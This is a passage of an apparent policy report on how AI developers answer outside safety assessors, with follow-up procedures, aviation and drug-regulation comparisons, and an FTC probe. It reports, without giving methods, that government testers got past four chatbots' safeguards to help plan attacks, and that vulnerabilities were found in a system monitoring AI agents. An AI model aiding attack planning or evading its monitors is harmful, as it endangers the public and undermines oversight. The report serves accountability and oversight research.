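Some of the coding depends on judgment, especially about what counts as "proportionate". But another team would have to reclassify 65 of the 154 findings to bring the figure below half, so ordinary disagreement between coders is unlikely to overturn the result.

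The study is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore most warnings, but strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. This is a serious problem in itself, because an assessor who doesn't know about a fix can't test it, other developers can't copy it, and nobody can complain if the company later removes it. Researchers could learn more about what companies did by picking 30 of the 154 findings at random and repeating the original tests on the companies' current models.

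No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study by the end of November. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published six months earlier, called independent evaluations critical and recommended ways to design them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal ones. A company can sincerely hold both views without promising to respond to an assessor's findings.

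### Four written replies

On the day the study came out, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released an investigation that did get replies. Its staff had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the staff got past each platform's safeguards within 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and the GAO judged the plans largely viable.

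All four developers responded in writing, and the GAO addressed their objections. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given any advantage (uplift) over an ordinary internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses, reran them on the newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported that this model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The GAO did not independently verify this.

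All four developers replied, which suggests that developers will answer when an official body asks them to, although most non-profit assessors have much less standing than the GAO, Congress's auditor. The content of the replies was less impressive. Google pointed to continuing improvements, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its safeguards. General statements like these would probably not meet the Belfer Center definition. Outsiders also can't tell which fix addresses which finding, because the GAO did not say which chatbot produced which result.

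### What a follow-up procedure would contain

A follow-up procedure needs a named recipient, a deadline, a written response, a retest, publication and a way to escalate. OpenAI completed several of these steps in response to the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before the process broke down.

The company would name an executive to receive findings, and the assessor would send a copy to the board's safety committee. Otherwise a report can sit with a research team that has no authority to delay a launch. The company might have three days to confirm receipt and 30 to respond in full. For a jailbreak that already works on a public model, a full response within a few days would be more sensible.

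In its response, the company would say that it had fixed the problem, would fix it by a stated date, or rejected the finding. It needs the option to reject a finding because outside tests can be wrong. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that results are often weak evidence about a model outside the test's settings. But a company that rejects a finding should give reasons that others can check, as Anthropic did when it asked about internet searches.

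After a fix, the original assessor would test the final version. This step failed with GPT-5.5, and Brundage and colleagues write that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. The assessor should add new variants of the test, since a company could train its model to pass the old one, and run enough attempts to show whether the fix worked. GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the AI Security Institute's runs. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired version did so less than 5% of the time, the institute would need 59 runs without a completed attack.

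The assessor would publish the finding and the company's response together, but withhold dangerous details until the company had fixed the flaw. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in March 2026 in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Describing these vulnerabilities before they were fixed would help anyone trying to get an agent past that system.

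*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that if a company misses the deadline or fails the retest, the matter should go first to its board and then to a regulator. Companies would write this escalation, the required responses and the checks on fixes into their safety frameworks. In California, SB 53 would then make these steps binding on large developers. The people under audit would have a fixed period to correct a draft report and could appeal to a review board.

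Someone still has to decide whether a response is good enough. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) predicts that most developers, when asked to account for themselves, will publish something, much of it "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". It suggests a small independent body, which does not yet exist, to judge the answers publicly by a fixed deadline and update its judgments every six months.

The paperwork from a formal procedure would be manageable for companies of this size, since the 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study came to about four a month across all developers. That number would rise as outside testing grew, so the procedure should cover only findings that meet a stated standard of severity.

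### Aviation and medicines

Researchers at the Belfer Center compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules for response and follow-up could make AI companies more consistent. The American systems for air accidents and for inspecting medicine factories have rules of this kind.

| | Air accidents | Medicine factories | Frontier AI |
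|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The Secretary of Transportation, if the recommendation is to that department | The manufacturer | Whoever the company chooses, if anyone |
| Usual deadline | 90 days | 15 working days | None |
| What the public sees | The recommendation and the reply | Warning letters | What the assessor is free to publish |
| Who checks the fix | The accident investigators assess the reply | The regulator, often by inspecting again | The assessor, if the company grants access again |
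| If the answer is poor | The aviation regulator can order changes to aircraft | The regulator can ask a court to seize products or stop production | The assessor can criticise the company |

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. It still has influence because a government department has to respond to them publicly and the aviation regulator can set binding rules for every airline and manufacturer. An AI assessor could work the same way without any power over companies, but it would need a regulator to send its findings to.

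The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. A plane crash is public and leaves wreckage and recordings, but a dangerous capability may leave no trace outside the developer's own records. The 90-day deadline is also too long for AI, because a developer may have replaced its model by then. It is a reasonable time to consider a change to an airliner, which can stay in service for decades.

A drug manufacturer has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Newman and colleagues cite pharmaceuticals and food safety as industries where manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of safety, and argue that there is little justification left for exempting AI. They want response plans to include refusing a release.

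Drug regulators' rules for following up a warning transfer to AI much better than their rules for approving a product. A drug has a fixed formula and an approved use, and regulators know fairly well what a good trial looks like. A general-purpose model has many uses, its developer may change it every few weeks, and researchers still disagree about how to test it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty batch of a drug.

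### When a company breaks its own promise

If a company breaks a promise, its employees can refuse work, resign or complain to the board, and its directors can replace the chief executive. The two groups don't always agree. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a missed threshold, but it showed that a board's formal power can have little effect if employees side with the executive.

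Business customers could write a developer's safety framework into their contracts and cancel or claim damages if the developer broke it. Insurers could make cover depend on outside tests, or charge more to a company that skipped them. Either would cost the developer money without requiring a new law. But a customer can't act on a breach it doesn't know about, and insurers have little experience pricing rare disasters. Most of these agreements are private, so outsiders would seldom learn that a customer or insurer had penalized a developer under one.

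Courts can award damages or order a company to change its conduct. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors, and California's attorney general filed the case about loss-of-control incidents in November. The eight-state case is about harm to users, so it would not settle whether a court can hold a company to its own capability thresholds.

### The Federal Trade Commission probe

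American officials have used consumer-protection law against several AI developers at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. If a company told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and then skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes what followed:

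- On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.
- On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them.
- By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company.

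The FTC's request for marketing material matters because a deception case compares what a company told people with what it did. But Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation.

The FTC's investigation may affect companies even without a verdict. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The investigation also covers METR, which helped both companies analyse safety incidents. METR's records could be valuable evidence, but developers may share less with an assessor if they expect the FTC to obtain its files.

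An FTC case often ends in a consent order, in which a company agrees to specific conduct for many years and faces penalties if it breaks the agreement. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could turn an AI company's voluntary promise to test its models into a binding one.

FTC enforcement would work best for clear promises about products that people can buy. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that a company had misjudged whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. A model that only the company's staff use has no customers to deceive, so consumer-protection law is poorly suited to the thresholds on automated AI research.
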